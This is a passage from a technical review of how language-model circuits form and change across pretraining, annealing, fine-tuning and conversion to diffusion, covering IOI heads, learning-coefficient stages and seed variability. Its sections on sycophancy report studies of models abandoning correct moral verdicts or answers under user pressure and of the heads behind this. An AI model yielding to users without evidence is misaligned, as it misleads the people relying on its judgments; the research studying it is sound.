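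If Δ is close to zero, there is no sign that the model is using the part. A negative Δ means the part was helping, and a positive Δ means it was doing harm. The table applies this to Pythia 160M.

| Part | Present | Used | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model stores at the second "John" | Partly before training | By step 2,000 (Δ = +0.92) | By the end (Δ = −4.13) |
| The 21 copying heads | By step 2,000 | By step 2,000 (Δ = +0.80) | Possibly later |
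| Head 8.9 | By step 3,000 | By the end (Δ = −2.66) | By the end |

Most of these dates are the latest possible ones, because the researchers ran each test at only a few checkpoints. The copying heads are marked "possibly" because two methods disagree. In one test, the same 21 heads eventually became helpful. When the test used averages from sentences without a repeated name, their harmful effect shrank and was no longer consistent.

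The first row shows how far apart the dates can be. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the IOI study, reports that during the dip a simple classifier could detect with 99% accuracy whether the name was a repeat, using the activations at the second mention, while the model chose the right name on only 41% of the prompts. But the classifier also reached about 89% on an untrained model with random weights, so a high score is poor evidence that training has built anything and no evidence that the model uses the information.

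Even at one checkpoint, different information stored at the same position can have opposite effects. At step 2,000, Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction in activation space that best separates repeated from unrepeated names. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. The signal that "John" was a repeat may therefore have been slightly helpful already, even though the information at that position was harmful as a whole.

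An ability can also appear suddenly even though its parts developed gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) describes experiments that manipulate chosen activations throughout the training of a small transformer. The results point to three smaller circuits that develop smoothly and may interact to produce the abrupt appearance of induction heads. Such an ability would appear when the last necessary part became good enough, and the other parts could have formed much earlier.

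If a part's effect depends on which other parts exist, the part could go from harmful to helpful without changing. Researchers could test this in Pythia 160M by transplanting head 8.9 from the final model into the model at step 2,000, then replacing the outputs of the copying heads again. If the replacement now did harm, the copying heads were already in their working form at step 2,000 and only suppression was missing. If it still helped, the copying heads must have changed later in training or needed other parts as well.

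## What later training phases do to mechanisms found in pretraining

Most of the mechanisms described so far formed in the main phase of pretraining. A model usually goes through several more training phases before its developer releases it as a chatbot, and each phase can alter these mechanisms.

- In **mid-training**, or annealing, the developer lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, while the model trains on selected text. That text may include tasks that were rare before, and practice on them can change which components do the work.
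- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on example conversations with good answers. These have a chat format, with markers that show who is speaking, so heads that formed on plain text receive different input.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This can strengthen any component that favours the better answers, even if it responds to something incidental, such as agreement with the user.
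- In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks whether a sum is right. An answer that the model never tries can't earn a reward, so RL tends to build on what the model can already do.

Researchers call the model before SFT the base model and call the phases from SFT onward post-training. Tülu 3, for example, applies SFT, DPO and RL, in that order, to Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Other models go through only some of these phases.

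### OLMo 2 1B before and after annealing

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares ten OLMo 2 1B checkpoints on six tasks. Eight of the checkpoints come from main pretraining, and the other two were each annealed on about 51 billion further tokens.

The researchers first found a separate circuit for every example of a task, by taking the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. That is 27 of the model's 272 attention heads and MLPs. The task circuit, *S*, contains the components that appear in at least 95% of these small circuits. If *C*ᵢ is the circuit for example *i*, then

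reuse = the average of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|.

If 9 of an example's 27 components belong to the task circuit, that example's share is one third. Reuse compares examples within one checkpoint, so two checkpoints can have the same reuse without sharing any components.

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of pretraining, 19–26% of the 27 components (about five to seven) recurred in nearly every sentence of the IOI task, compared with 7% (about two) after annealing.

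The opposite happened on a multiple-choice copying task, in which the model reads a passage about coloured objects and gives the letter of the right colour. Accuracy rose from 38% to 98% at annealing, and reuse rose from at most 15% to 30–33%.

The second measure, necessity, puts the earlier comparison with random sets into a single number:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

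If a model normally scores 90%, and scores 60% without the random set and 15% without the circuit, necessity is 45/90, or 50%.

Most of the readings from before annealing are hard to interpret because the model could barely do the tasks. It got 2% of the additions right, so no ablation could lower its score by more than two points. It scored 27% on easy science questions with four options, about what guessing would give. An ablation might lower that score by stopping the model from naming a letter, which would not show how it answers science questions. The high reuse early in pretraining is also hard to interpret. The recurring components may be ones the model uses on any prompt, since circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their components in the five finished models the researchers also tested.

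IOI is the clearest case. With larger circuits, made from the top 30% of components, necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of pretraining and fell to 9–13% after annealing. This drop doesn't prove that another mechanism took over, because different sentences may have come to rely on different components, or other components may have begun to compensate for the missing ones. Necessity also falls if the random ablation does more damage, and removing a handful of random components already does substantial damage in a model this small.

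Researchers could take the circuit from the last checkpoint before annealing and ablate the same components in the annealed model to test whether they still matter. Annealing also changed both the training text and the learning rate, so a run that lowered the learning rate but kept the old text would help separate their effects.

### How much a model gives in, and on which questions

Researchers often blame post-training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to yield to a user's opinion or pressure without new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) traces sycophancy through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, each leading from a base model to a released one, in families that include OLMo, Apertus, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon.

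Each test begins with a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

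*P*(change of verdict after disagreement) − *P*(change of verdict after a neutral remark).

The neutral remark matters because, at the end of its main pretraining, OLMo 3 7B dropped the first verdict with an average probability of 0.46 even without pressure. An opposing opinion raised that probability by 0.24.

Yielding appeared at different times in different lineages:

- In OLMo 3 7B, the amount rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when text with instructions entered the mix.
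- K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint, and the amount showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints.
- Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised the amount from 0.10 to 0.27.

Post-training then moved the amount up in some lineages and down in others, typically by about 0.11.

Huang and Cai also recorded how strongly each of the 240 stories made a model yield, which they call its item map. To see how much of a released model's map was already present at an earlier checkpoint, they predicted it in two ways. One prediction used only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, and the other added that checkpoint's own map. With *E*₁ and *E*₂ as the squared errors of the two predictions on stories held back for testing, the score is

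*I* = 1 − *E*₂/*E*₁.

A score of 0 means that the earlier map adds nothing, and the released model itself scores 1.

Base models had a median score of 0.03. The SFT checkpoints of the two main versions of OLMo 3 7B scored 0.53 and 0.89, and the DPO checkpoints scored 0.92 and 0.91. Another model trained from the same base was a poor guide. For Tülu 3 8B, one such model scored 0.19, while Tülu's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion made two models trained from Llama 3.1 8B more likely to change their verdicts. The probability rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for one and only from 0.49 to 0.60 for the other.

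In most lineages, the pattern never stabilised during pretraining. Patterns in neighbouring checkpoints of OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 predicted little of each other, with median scores between 0.01 and 0.13. K2-Horizon was the exception, with medians during mid-training of 0.60 in the 3.7-billion-parameter model and 0.43 in the 7-billion one, so much of its pattern persisted between checkpoints. Yet that pattern predicted little of the released model's, which suggests that even a stable pattern in a base model may not survive post-training.

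Five OLMo 3 models that went straight from the base to RL kept much more of the mechanisms found in pretraining. The base scored between 0.33 and 0.94 for these models, which suggests that the phases they skipped cause much of the change.

This series tracks the models' behaviour rather than their circuits. Huang and Cai found that a simple readout of the models' internal states improved some predictions, but they did not ablate anything or identify the components, so a new map could come from new heads or from the same heads receiving different input.

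### The heads behind giving in

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the heads behind a similar behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and studied cases where the cue changed a model's answer from right to wrong. They then replaced the outputs of a few heads with the outputs those heads produced for the same question without the cue. In three tuned models, replacing the outputs of eight heads restored 69–92% of the right answers across four kinds of cue, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%.

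In plain text, base models often followed cues, and in four of six model families they did so more than their tuned versions. In chat format, base models seldom followed cues, but most of them also seldom answered correctly, so there were few right answers for a cue to change. Comparing base and tuned models in chat format is therefore a poor test of whether post-training built this mechanism.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Eight heads chosen in Meta's own tuned version accounted for 54–73% of the abandoned answers. A little fine-tuning in chat format was apparently enough to make the model use heads it already had.

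RL increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. To locate the change, the researchers ran the pre-RL and post-RL checkpoints with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the cue. This moved cue influence in each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to the other's level.

The evidence for the location is weaker in Tülu 3. Some random sets of layers moved the effect just as much, and these sets included the layer with another important head of the circuit. New random sets that avoided all the circuit's layers moved the effect by less than 30%, but the change may still act partly through that head's layer.

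The heads themselves changed less. When the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into tuned models, these models followed cues about as often as before. This could explain why two models from one base yield on different questions, since both could keep the same heads while the layers that feed them change. Huang and Cai used other questions and did not examine these heads, so this explanation remains a guess.

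### Does fine-tuning keep the old circuit?

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the things in a text, such as which box holds the apple. They found that fine-tuning improved this ability while largely preserving the original circuit. More recent work supports this finding for some kinds of training and tasks but not others.

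Gupta and Gupta (2026) provide some of the best evidence for preservation in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They studied what a model does when a text contradicts a fact it has memorized. They trained nine versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with SFT, DPO or RL. DPO worked best, raising the share of answers that followed the text from 59% to 96% on questions like those used in training.

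In six of the nine versions, a new search for the eight heads that mattered most for following the text found seven or eight of the starting model's eight. None of these heads was among the top eight for recalling facts from memory. Ablating the heads for following the text lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on that task and by only 0.35 on recall, so the overlap with the starting model doesn't come from heads that matter for every task.

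Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the model's average activation when it followed memory from its average when it followed the text. Subtracting this direction from the DPO version's activations cut the share of answers that followed the text to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction of equal length. It also made the model give a clear answer less often, so not all of the drop is a return to memorized facts. The DPO version's improvement depended on something that was present before this training. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't cover the step from a base model to its first tuned version.

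Fine-tuning has a different effect when a model starts out bad at the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and two other models on arithmetic and similar problems, and searched for circuits at successive checkpoints. Most components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did.

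Part of that gap comes from the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so connections will nearly always appear less stable than components. Repeated searches of a single checkpoint can also return different connections, as an earlier section described. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the connections found in one model hold in the other just because the same heads appear in both.

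Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found larger changes when they fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Attention components changed more than MLPs, even on a pronoun task that the model already did well. They measured change by adding up the differences in every connection's effect:

distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|.

This measure can't distinguish a stronger circuit from a new one. If fine-tuning doubles two connections with effects of 1 and 2, the distance is 3, even though the circuit has the same parts. The researchers also report that many important components were new, so strengthening can't fully explain the change.

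They then tested whether the old circuit is a useful guide to further training. They froze all but the 800 most important components for a task and fine-tuned those. The model did better than with unrestricted fine-tuning, but it did about equally well when they chose the 800 at random. Arithmetic improved more when they started again and trained components from the circuit that unrestricted fine-tuning had produced.

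The type of training may matter too. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on science questions, first with SFT and then with RL. The SFT version kept 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the RL version kept 68%. However, the SFT circuit contained 46% of all the model's heads and the RL circuit 51%, so a random set of heads the size of the SFT circuit would include almost as many of the original heads.

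How much fine-tuning appears to change a model can depend on what researchers measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that a model's activations pointed in almost the same direction before and after SFT, but that the features identified in them by a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model differed considerably. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, RL made internal connections more active and their activity more varied.

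*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that emerge in the circuits of reasoning models during post-training. It also reports experiments that amplify or weaken the same heads in the original model. If amplifying a head already helps in the original model, post-training may have strengthened the head instead of giving it a new function.

### Converting a model to masked diffusion

Some developers make a more drastic change after pretraining by converting an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind of language model, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Because training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, these developers take an autoregressive model and train it further on the new task.

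Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models with their converted versions: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA 2 with DiffuLLaMA. For each task they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. They measured how many the two models shared, and how deep in the network the important components lay. If *A*ₗ is the total importance of the components in layer *l*, the average depth is

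Σ *lA*ₗ / Σ *A*ₗ.

A model can solve two of the four tasks, IOI and greater-than, from the preceding text. The other two, Countdown and infilling, require it to consider the whole answer. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a text.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
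|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Part of the IOI circuit survived. Qwen and Dream shared about 324 of their 1,000 connections. Ablating these cut accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of unshared connections left it at 92%. On Countdown, the two models shared only about 16 connections, and the important components moved from the middle of the network to the early layers. Ablating the early structures did more harm than comparable ablations elsewhere.

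The change in a circuit's depth separates the two kinds of task better than the overlap in connections does. Qwen and Dream shared more connections on infilling than on IOI, yet the infilling computation moved ten layers earlier. Greater-than fell in between, with a moderate shift towards earlier layers. The circuits for IOI and greater-than did not survive whole, since more than half of each model's connections are unshared even at the highest overlap in the table.

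These sets of 1,000 connections are also not complete circuits. Kong and colleagues analysed only examples that both models of a pair got right, about 20% of the examples for Countdown. Conversion changed the training task, the text and the direction of attention together, so the comparison can't show which of these changes moved the computation.

### Carrying a finding from a base model to its tuned version

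Findings about which heads perform a general operation, such as attending to a user's suggestion or choosing a text over memory, are the most likely to hold after later training. Such heads have often kept their roles through SFT, DPO and RL. However, how strongly the model relies on them, and on which prompts, can change a great deal and needs to be measured again. Exact connections also need new measurements, as does almost everything after a conversion to masked diffusion. Negative results carry over poorly too, because a mechanism that seems inactive in a base model may become active after a little training in chat format.

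Even for the best candidates, the evidence justifies only an expectation until someone tests the tuned model. For the invented head 8.3, which copies "Mary" in the base model, the test would have three parts:

1. Ablate head 8.3 in the tuned model, in plain text and in chat format, and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layer. This shows whether the head still contributes, and whether it does so in the format that users see.
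2. Search the tuned model afresh for heads that copy names. Compare the result with a repeated search of the base model, to allow for chance differences, and with the heads for an unrelated task. This would reveal a new head that the first test misses.
3. Ablate the whole base circuit in both models to find out whether any improvement runs through it. Suppose that tuning raises the logit difference from 3 to 5. If the ablation brings both models down to 1, the improvement depended on the old circuit. If it leaves the tuned model at 3, the improvement came from somewhere else.

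The first part takes little work because it needs no new search. If it succeeds, it justifies the claim that head 8.3 still copies names in the tuned model. Claiming that the whole mechanism persisted also requires the second part and a check that the heads still work together in the same way.

When the exact model of interest is unavailable for testing, its most recent earlier checkpoint is a better substitute than a sibling trained from the same base, at least for sycophancy. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most. Testing its DPO checkpoint identified 90% of them, while testing a sibling identified 50%.

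## Whether stages hold from one training run to the next

Reporting a stage is useful only if other researchers can find it in their own training runs. They need a way to date checkpoints that works for both the original run and theirs, and the two runs must go through the same events in roughly the same order.

### Choosing a clock

Researchers can date a checkpoint by its step number, the tokens the model has seen, the fraction of the run completed, the loss, or an event such as the formation of induction heads. Within Pythia the first three are interchangeable, because every model has the same batch size and length of training. Induction heads appear in these models around step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the 300-billion-token run.

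If another group trains a model on 3 trillion tokens, with batches twice as large as Pythia's, the checkpoint that corresponds to Pythia's step 1,000 depends on whether the group measures progress in steps, tokens, or the fraction of training completed.

| Clock | Corresponding checkpoint in the longer run |
|---|---|
| Same step | Step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens) |
| Same number of tokens | Step 500 (2.1 billion) |
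| Same fraction of the run | Step 5,000 (21 billion) |
| Same loss | Whichever checkpoint has that loss |
| Same event | The first checkpoint with induction heads |

The first three answers differ by up to a factor of ten. The fraction of the run completed is a poor predictor of early events, since a model at 2 billion tokens has trained on the same amount of text whether its developer plans to stop at 300 billion or 3 trillion. The fraction is more relevant late in a run, because developers usually lower the learning rate according to the planned length.

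The loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the same value can mean different things in two model families. The loss can also fall steadily while a particular ability gets worse, as it did when Pythia 160M began to favour the repeated name on the IOI task.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that the number of training tokens doesn't determine when induction heads form either. With larger batches or longer contexts, they formed after fewer steps but more tokens. If the same holds for the 3-trillion-token run, its induction heads will form between steps 500 and 1,000, earlier than an estimate based on steps and later than one based on tokens.

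That leaves the event itself. The drawback is that someone must already know which events to look for.

### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers try to find stage boundaries without choosing an event in advance. They track the local learning coefficient (LLC), a single number that describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's weights, and look for points where it stops rising or falling. Carroll and colleagues used the same number as a measure of complexity to explain why one solution replaces another.

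Imagine all the small changes to a model's weights that raise its loss by less than a tolerance ε. Together they fill a region around the current weights. If *V*(ε) is the volume of this region, then for small ε

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1),

where λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that is often 1. When *m* is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. As *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) puts it, λ measures the extra information needed to halve an error that is already small. With λ = 10, for example, halving the error takes 10 more bits.

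In a model with a single weight *w*, if the loss rises as *w*², it stays below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is 2ε^½, so the exponent λ is ½. If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The table gives three examples with three weights.

| Rise in loss | λ |
|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² | ½ + ½ + ½ = 1½ |
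| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | ½ + ½ + 0 = 1 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ | ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 |

A low λ therefore means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the model is simpler than its number of weights suggests. Steepness doesn't affect λ. If the loss rose as 100*w*², the range would be narrower at every tolerance, but it would shrink at the same rate as the tolerance was reduced, and λ would still be ½.

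Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a way to estimate it by making many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint and measuring how much worse they are on average:

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the altered copies − loss of the checkpoint),

where *n* is the number of samples and β sets how strongly the procedure favours copies with a low loss. A further setting keeps the copies close to the original.

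The theory applies only to weights at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at a local minimum. The estimates still behave sensibly there, but nobody has fully explained why. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust the order of two estimates more than their values.

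### Five stages in a two-layer model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps of about 100,000 tokens each. They placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then used other tests to find what changed in each stage.

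| Stage | Steps | Tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Up to 92 million | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 92–670 million | It began to use word position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 670–870 million | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.7 billion | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
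| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.7–5.1 billion | The tests found no significant change |

The local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity, fell during stage LM3, just as previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain the drop.

How closely the model's timing matches Pythia's depends on how training progress is measured. Its induction heads formed after about ten times as many training steps as Pythia's, and 17–34% of the way through the run instead of 0.7%. The token counts are much closer, at 0.9–1.7 billion for the model and about 2 billion for Pythia.

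### How the choice of measure moves a boundary

Once researchers have fixed the settings, a program can find the boundaries automatically, but the settings matter. Hoogland and colleagues list the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the slope below which a curve counts as level, and whether they calculate that slope against the step *t* or its logarithm. Since

*d*λ/*d*(log *t*) = *t* × *d*λ/*dt*,

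the two slopes are zero at the same steps, but they can disagree about places where the curve only nearly levels off. A slope of 0.001 per step becomes 0.9 at step 900 and 17 at step 17,000. With a cut-off of 1, the logarithmic version would accept the first as a possible boundary and reject the second.

A different measure can miss boundaries between stages. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer on in-context linear regression and found five stages in its LLC curve. Standard measures of the curvature of the loss around the weights showed only one of the four boundaries. In the third and fourth stages, the LLC fell and the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, a loss of ability that its average performance alone would not have shown.

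Stage boundaries for the whole model may also differ from those for the attention head a researcher is studying. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of one head at a time in the two-layer language model, keeping all the other weights fixed. Heads with the same function had LLC curves with similar shapes and turning points, while heads with different functions had different curves. The two induction heads ended with nearly the same LLC on general text. On computer code, however, one had a much higher LLC, and ablations confirmed that it was more involved in patterns of punctuation and special characters.

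Even when researchers name the event they are dating, the date depends on the test they use. In the two-layer model, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to read and write in the same part of the residual stream during LM2, before their attention patterns changed. A researcher who compared the heads' weights would therefore date the start of the circuit earlier than one who watched where the heads attended.

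Numbering the stages causes another problem. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model and found that at step 900 it, too, finished learning which token tends to follow the current one. But its LLC curve had an extra boundary around step 400, so step 900 was its second boundary instead of its first. "After the first boundary" would therefore refer to different events in the two models, unlike "after the model has learned which tokens follow each other".

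### What recurs from seed to seed

Hoogland and colleagues trained the two-layer model with five different seeds, and the first four stages appeared in every run. In three of the runs, the last stage split into further stages, but LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so the extra boundaries may mean little.

Trott looked for similar regularity in larger models, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott scored each head by how much of its attention it gives to the previous token, averaged over sentences from ten English stories, and tracked the highest score in each of the 36 models across 16 checkpoints.

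The score began to rise around step 1,000 in models of all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest models, for example, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

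Trott had few checkpoints around the expected onset, which lies between steps 512 and 2,000, so a difference of several hundred steps between two models could go undetected. Any set of curves that start low, rise once and stay high will also fit a common curve fairly well. The result is good evidence that the rise comes early and within a factor of about four in training time, but weaker evidence that it comes at a precise step.

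These runs also can't show whether the stage of training is best measured in steps, tokens or the fraction of the run completed, because Pythia models that match on one of these match on all three. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models rely on those heads.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the course of development more broadly. They trained the two-layer model from Hoogland and colleagues' study with four seeds and measured susceptibilities, which show how each attention head affects the prediction of each token. To measure one, they make many small random changes to a head's weights. For each change they record how much the loss rises on text in general, *A*, and how much the loss on one particular token exceeds the general loss, *B*. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the two:

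χ = −Cov(*A*, *B*).

Suppose three changes to a head give *A* = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and *B* = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the token "leys" in "the Durs-leys". The changes that do the most general damage also do the most extra damage to this prediction. The covariance is about 0.013, so χ is about −0.013. The negative sign suggests that the head helps to predict "leys", while a positive sign would suggest that it hinders the prediction.

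The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang, Baker and colleagues calculated these for about 260,000 tokens and used a program to map them, with similar values close together. At step 900, different types of token were mostly mixed together. By step 17,500, the end of LM4, tokens that complete a repeated phrase had moved to one side and the ends of words to the other. Spaces that follow a run of other spaces formed a separate group, which suggests that the model had learned to count them.

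The same types of token ended up in similar places on the map with all four seeds, even though the induction heads varied: 1.6 and 1.7 with the first seed, 1.0 with the second, 1.6 with the third, and 1.1 and 1.3 with the fourth. The boundaries between stages shifted only slightly. The group of spaces was less consistent. With the first two seeds, it broke away from the rest of the map and later rejoined it, but with the other two it never broke away.

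Wang, Baker and colleagues judged the similarity of the maps mostly by eye. Also, a single direction, whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token, accounts for 95% of the variation in the susceptibilities, so the maps would share a long, thin shape even if their finer details differed. The average susceptibilities for each type of token are better evidence. They followed similar curves with all four seeds and differed most late in training.

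### The same ability at different times, or never

Results on particular abilities are much less regular. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, again from 14 to 410 million parameters. One test used a sequence of numbers that restarts after 9 and stops at 8, so the next token should be "9". They dated the ability to the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was right.

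Models of the same size trained from different seeds learned to continue the sequence at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The researchers found the same general pattern in three other tests, including indirect object identification (IOI).

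The probability of the right token usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next. To find out why, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of some heads with the same heads' patterns from the next checkpoint. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. They had chosen these heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the number 16 means little, but the result shows that much of the jump came from changes in where the heads attend.

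These are largely the same runs that looked regular in Trott's experiment. The two findings are compatible because Trott needed only one head somewhere in the model to attend to the previous token. Continuing the sequence takes at least two heads with complementary patterns, and the right token must also score higher than every other token on one particular prompt. A slight difference between two models can therefore change the timing considerably. Baherwani and colleagues report that the results also hold with several prompts, although the timing varies somewhat between prompts.

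They searched for each date by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, which works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it. They checked this assumption, and it held for their tests. It would fail for abilities that come and go, like those in the Omniglot experiments.

In artificial tasks, the order of events can also depend on chance. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The models learned the outputs in sudden steps, and the order differed between seeds. No output depended on another, and all were about equally complex. An induction head, by contrast, depends on a previous-token head, so their order is less likely to vary by chance. A shared sequence of stages is therefore most plausible where one part depends on another or is much easier to learn.

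### The same accuracy with a different readout

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, found that two runs can reach the same accuracy at a similar time and still respond differently to tests of how they get their answers. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on lists of statements in an artificial language. An English equivalent might say five times that Anna lives in Rome, then once that she lives in Oslo, then ask where she lives. The right answer is the most recent city, Oslo. But the old city always occurs several times and the new one only once, so a model could also answer correctly by choosing the rarer city.

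To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited the lists so that Rome occurred once and Oslo several times, with Oslo still the most recent. They recorded the share of edited lists on which a model favoured Rome more than it had before the edit. A share near 1 indicates that the model favours rare values, and a share near 0 indicates that it favours repeated ones. The edit should not shift a model that uses only recency in either direction.

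They trained models on 25 versions of the language, using three seeds for each. All 75 models were right at least 99.9% of the time on ordinary lists, but in 13 of the 25 versions the share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme case, the three seeds gave shares of 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98, while the choice of test lists could account for an error of only about 0.025. A researcher who ran only one seed could therefore have confidently reported a result in either direction.

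The readout also changed within runs. One model could reliably look up answers by step 5,000, but its share stayed between 0.23 and 0.36 from step 6,000 to step 10,000. The share rose to 0.86 at step 12,000 and later settled at 0.94. Accuracy was 100% at all these checkpoints, and the change did not show in the loss curve. A claim about how this model does the task would need a narrower stage than "after the model has learned the task".

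The learning-rate schedule also affected the results. Liao and Liang retrained some models with the same seed and data but lowered the learning rate over twice as many steps. In three versions of the language, the models learned to look up answers by step 1,000 under both schedules. But with the slower schedule, the final share rose from 0.45 to 0.98 in one version and from 0.47 to 0.79 in another, and hardly changed in the third.

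Models learned to look up answers at much more consistent times. When the old value occurred three times, the average for each seed was between 4,220 and 6,100 steps. With five occurrences it was between 1,740 and 2,660, and with eight it was between 740 and 1,180. Liao and Liang conclude that the training data determine when a mechanism appears but not which mechanism appears.

That conclusion fits their language, in which the two rules agree on every training example, so the data can't favour either. In ordinary text, two such rules will sometimes make different predictions, and the data can then favour one of them. Different shares show that the models would behave differently on lists unlike those in training, but they don't prove that the models contain different circuits, because the readout measures how a model reacts to repetition without identifying the components responsible.

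### What a table of training stages could contain

Researchers could already draw up a small table of training stages for a few families of models. Like the series of stages for chick embryos, the table would define each stage by something observable and treat its timing as a guide. Two families have enough repeated runs for a first version.

| Event | Models | Runs | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
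| The model has learned which token tends to follow the current one | Two-layer attention-only, 3 million parameters | Five | Step 900 (92 million tokens) |
| Induction heads form | The same | Four | Steps 8,500–17,000 (0.9–1.7 billion) |
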